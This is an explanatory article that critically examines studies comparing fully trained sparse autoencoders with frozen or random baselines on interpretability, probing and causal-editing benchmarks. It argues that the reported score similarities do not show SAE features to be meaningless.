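According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline matched them on all three. The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 in probing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 in editing.

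### How close the scores are

Guessing gives a probing score of 0.5, so the raw scores look closer than they are. The trained SAE's best feature beats guessing by 0.221. The frozen decoder's best feature beats it by 0.192, which is 87% of the trained SAE's margin. The margin is 72% of the trained SAE's for the soft-frozen decoder and 62% for the frozen encoder.

Editing scores have a similar baseline. An edit that does nothing fails to change the intended fact but leaves all the others intact, so it scores about 0.5. The frozen decoder improves on that score by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE does.

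In two of the three network layers tested, we can learn very little about any SAE from the editing test. Even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and 0.53 in layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. One frozen SAE for Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, but still scored 0.485 in editing. Because a failed SAE can score that close to a trained one, similar scores for other frozen SAEs can't show that training was unnecessary.

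Across all the models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than the restricted version in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It explained more variance in all 30. With only three training runs per version, the nonsignificant comparisons don't establish that the two versions were equally good.

Chanin's 2026 audit of the same benchmark estimated how large a gap between scores must be to be reliable. On a standard SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, two single scores on the one-feature probing test had to differ by at least 0.035. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029 and wasn't significant. The interpretability gap of 0.02 is probably within the noise too. Chanin's threshold of 0.016 is for averages over 1,000 features, and Korznikov and colleagues used only 200, which makes their averages noisier.

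A more precise test could settle whether the probing gap is real. The 113-dataset version, based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, has a threshold of only 0.004 for one feature because it uses far more data than the usual five-dataset version.

### How random a frozen dictionary is

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to represent the network's true features. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 random starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, so almost certainly none of the restricted directions can point exactly along that feature. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the SAE must work by combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments".

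The probability is right, but a direction doesn't have to point exactly along a feature to carry information about it. Let r be the random starting direction and f a true feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The restriction allows the direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This vector has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the true feature.

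Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02, so the learned component can be nearly 30 times as large as a typical chance overlap. Reconstructing f from d alone would remove 36% of the squared error, compared with 0.04% for a typical random direction and usually less than 1% for even the closest of 73,728 random directions.

A soft-frozen direction like d is far from random, but it would still fail the recovery tests used with artificial data, which require a similarity of about 0.8 with the true feature.

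Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary SAE train. After 10% of its training, the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while its directions still had similarities of around 0.8 with their starting points. They think this suggests that SAEs improve mostly by making small adjustments to random directions. But a similarity of 0.8 means that a direction has turned by 37°, which could reflect a good deal of learning.

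They also tried stricter limits. In this table, the last row is a fully frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
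| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that the probing and editing scores are stable between 0.80 and 0.95. But at 0.95 the learned component of the directions can still be 0.31, about 15 times a typical chance overlap. When this component is zero, the editing score drops most of the way to 0.5. The learned component therefore seems to account for much of the editing score.

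Probing doesn't follow the same pattern, perhaps because its score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The interpretability score also depends on this, and it didn't change when Chanin shuffled an SAE's directions. SAEs with frozen or soft-frozen decoders still have fully trained encoders. Their good scores on these two tests therefore show that an encoder can learn recognisable patterns of activity even if the directions are random, but not that random patterns of activity look meaningful.

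The frozen decoder in the main comparison is also only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so the directions tend to point where the activations vary most. Compared with drawing directions evenly from the whole space, this raised the explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570 and the probing score from 0.669 to 0.692.

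To make its edits, RAVEL trains a mask that chooses which feature values to swap, so it can pick a useful group of features from a large dictionary. A good score shows that the dictionary contains such a group, but not that any single feature represents "country".

### What the frozen encoder adds

The frozen encoder is the only version that tests whether a feature with a random pattern of activity can look meaningful. Each of its features fires when the activation's projection onto a random direction exceeds a learned threshold, as in the invented example of a random direction with nearly pure examples.

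Most of these features are hard to interpret, which is evidence that training the encoder matters, but a large minority, 30%, are not. Among the best-scoring features, the researchers found one that responds to the names of sports teams. The encoder did not learn this response in training, so a clear theme and a good description don't prove that an SAE has learned a feature.

The network in this experiment was fully trained, however, so it may well represent sports teams consistently, and a random direction could pick this up by chance. The result therefore casts doubt on whether the feature's direction is special, but not on whether the network represents the concept. To test that, researchers would have to combine the two controls and train a dictionary with a frozen encoder on a network with random weights. The Heap results suggest that any interpretable features would then mostly respond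 to single tokens.

### Weak measures and meaningless features

A measure can fail to distinguish good features from bad ones even when good ones exist, so these studies don't show that SAE features are meaningless.

If a feature is equally likely to score above 0.8 whether it comes from a trained network or a random one, then a score above 0.8 is not evidence for or against the feature reflecting something learned. Any other evidence that it does still counts.

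In a less extreme case, where the encoder is frozen, about 30% of features score above 0.7. Suppose 95% of a fully trained SAE's features do, which is an assumption but a plausible one given their average score of 0.90. A score above 0.7 then multiplies the odds that the encoder's training shaped the feature by 0.95/0.30, or about three. This is modest evidence for a claim about any one feature.

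Heap and colleagues draw the same distinction. They claim that a high average score doesn't establish that an SAE has found information present only in trained models. They say they aren't claiming that SAEs fail to capture such information. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the current title attributes the problem to the measures.

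Korznikov and colleagues are less consistent. In the abstract of their February 2026 preprint, they conclude that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", which is a claim about SAEs themselves. In the discussion, they say more cautiously that the work is meant to improve standards of evaluation and is "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". They also state the artificial-data result more narrowly in the abstract on the ICML website, where they say that strong reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee that an SAE has recovered meaningful features. The experiments on real models support a similarly narrow conclusion about interpretability scores and one-feature probing.

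Korznikov and colleagues anticipate the objection that SAEs might represent concepts with groups of features even if single features are unreliable. They reply that researchers label and steer features one at a time, so a dictionary that only worked in groups would undermine these uses. They also point to the five-feature probing test, where the best restricted SAE was only 3–8% behind the trained one. In layer 12, though, the soft-frozen decoder fell much further behind with five features (0.723 against 0.849) than with one, so the trained dictionary seems to hold more information in small groups of features.

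Some kinds of evidence hold up better against such controls. For example, the two image-model measures fell clearly when Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE. A random network would also be unlikely to link a Greek sentence to a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, since nothing in the raw inputs connects them.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new SAE design, with the same data and settings, and repeating the runs where possible. They advise examining the gap on each measure separately instead of giving a single pass or fail. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using a random network as a baseline and measuring how abstract the features are.
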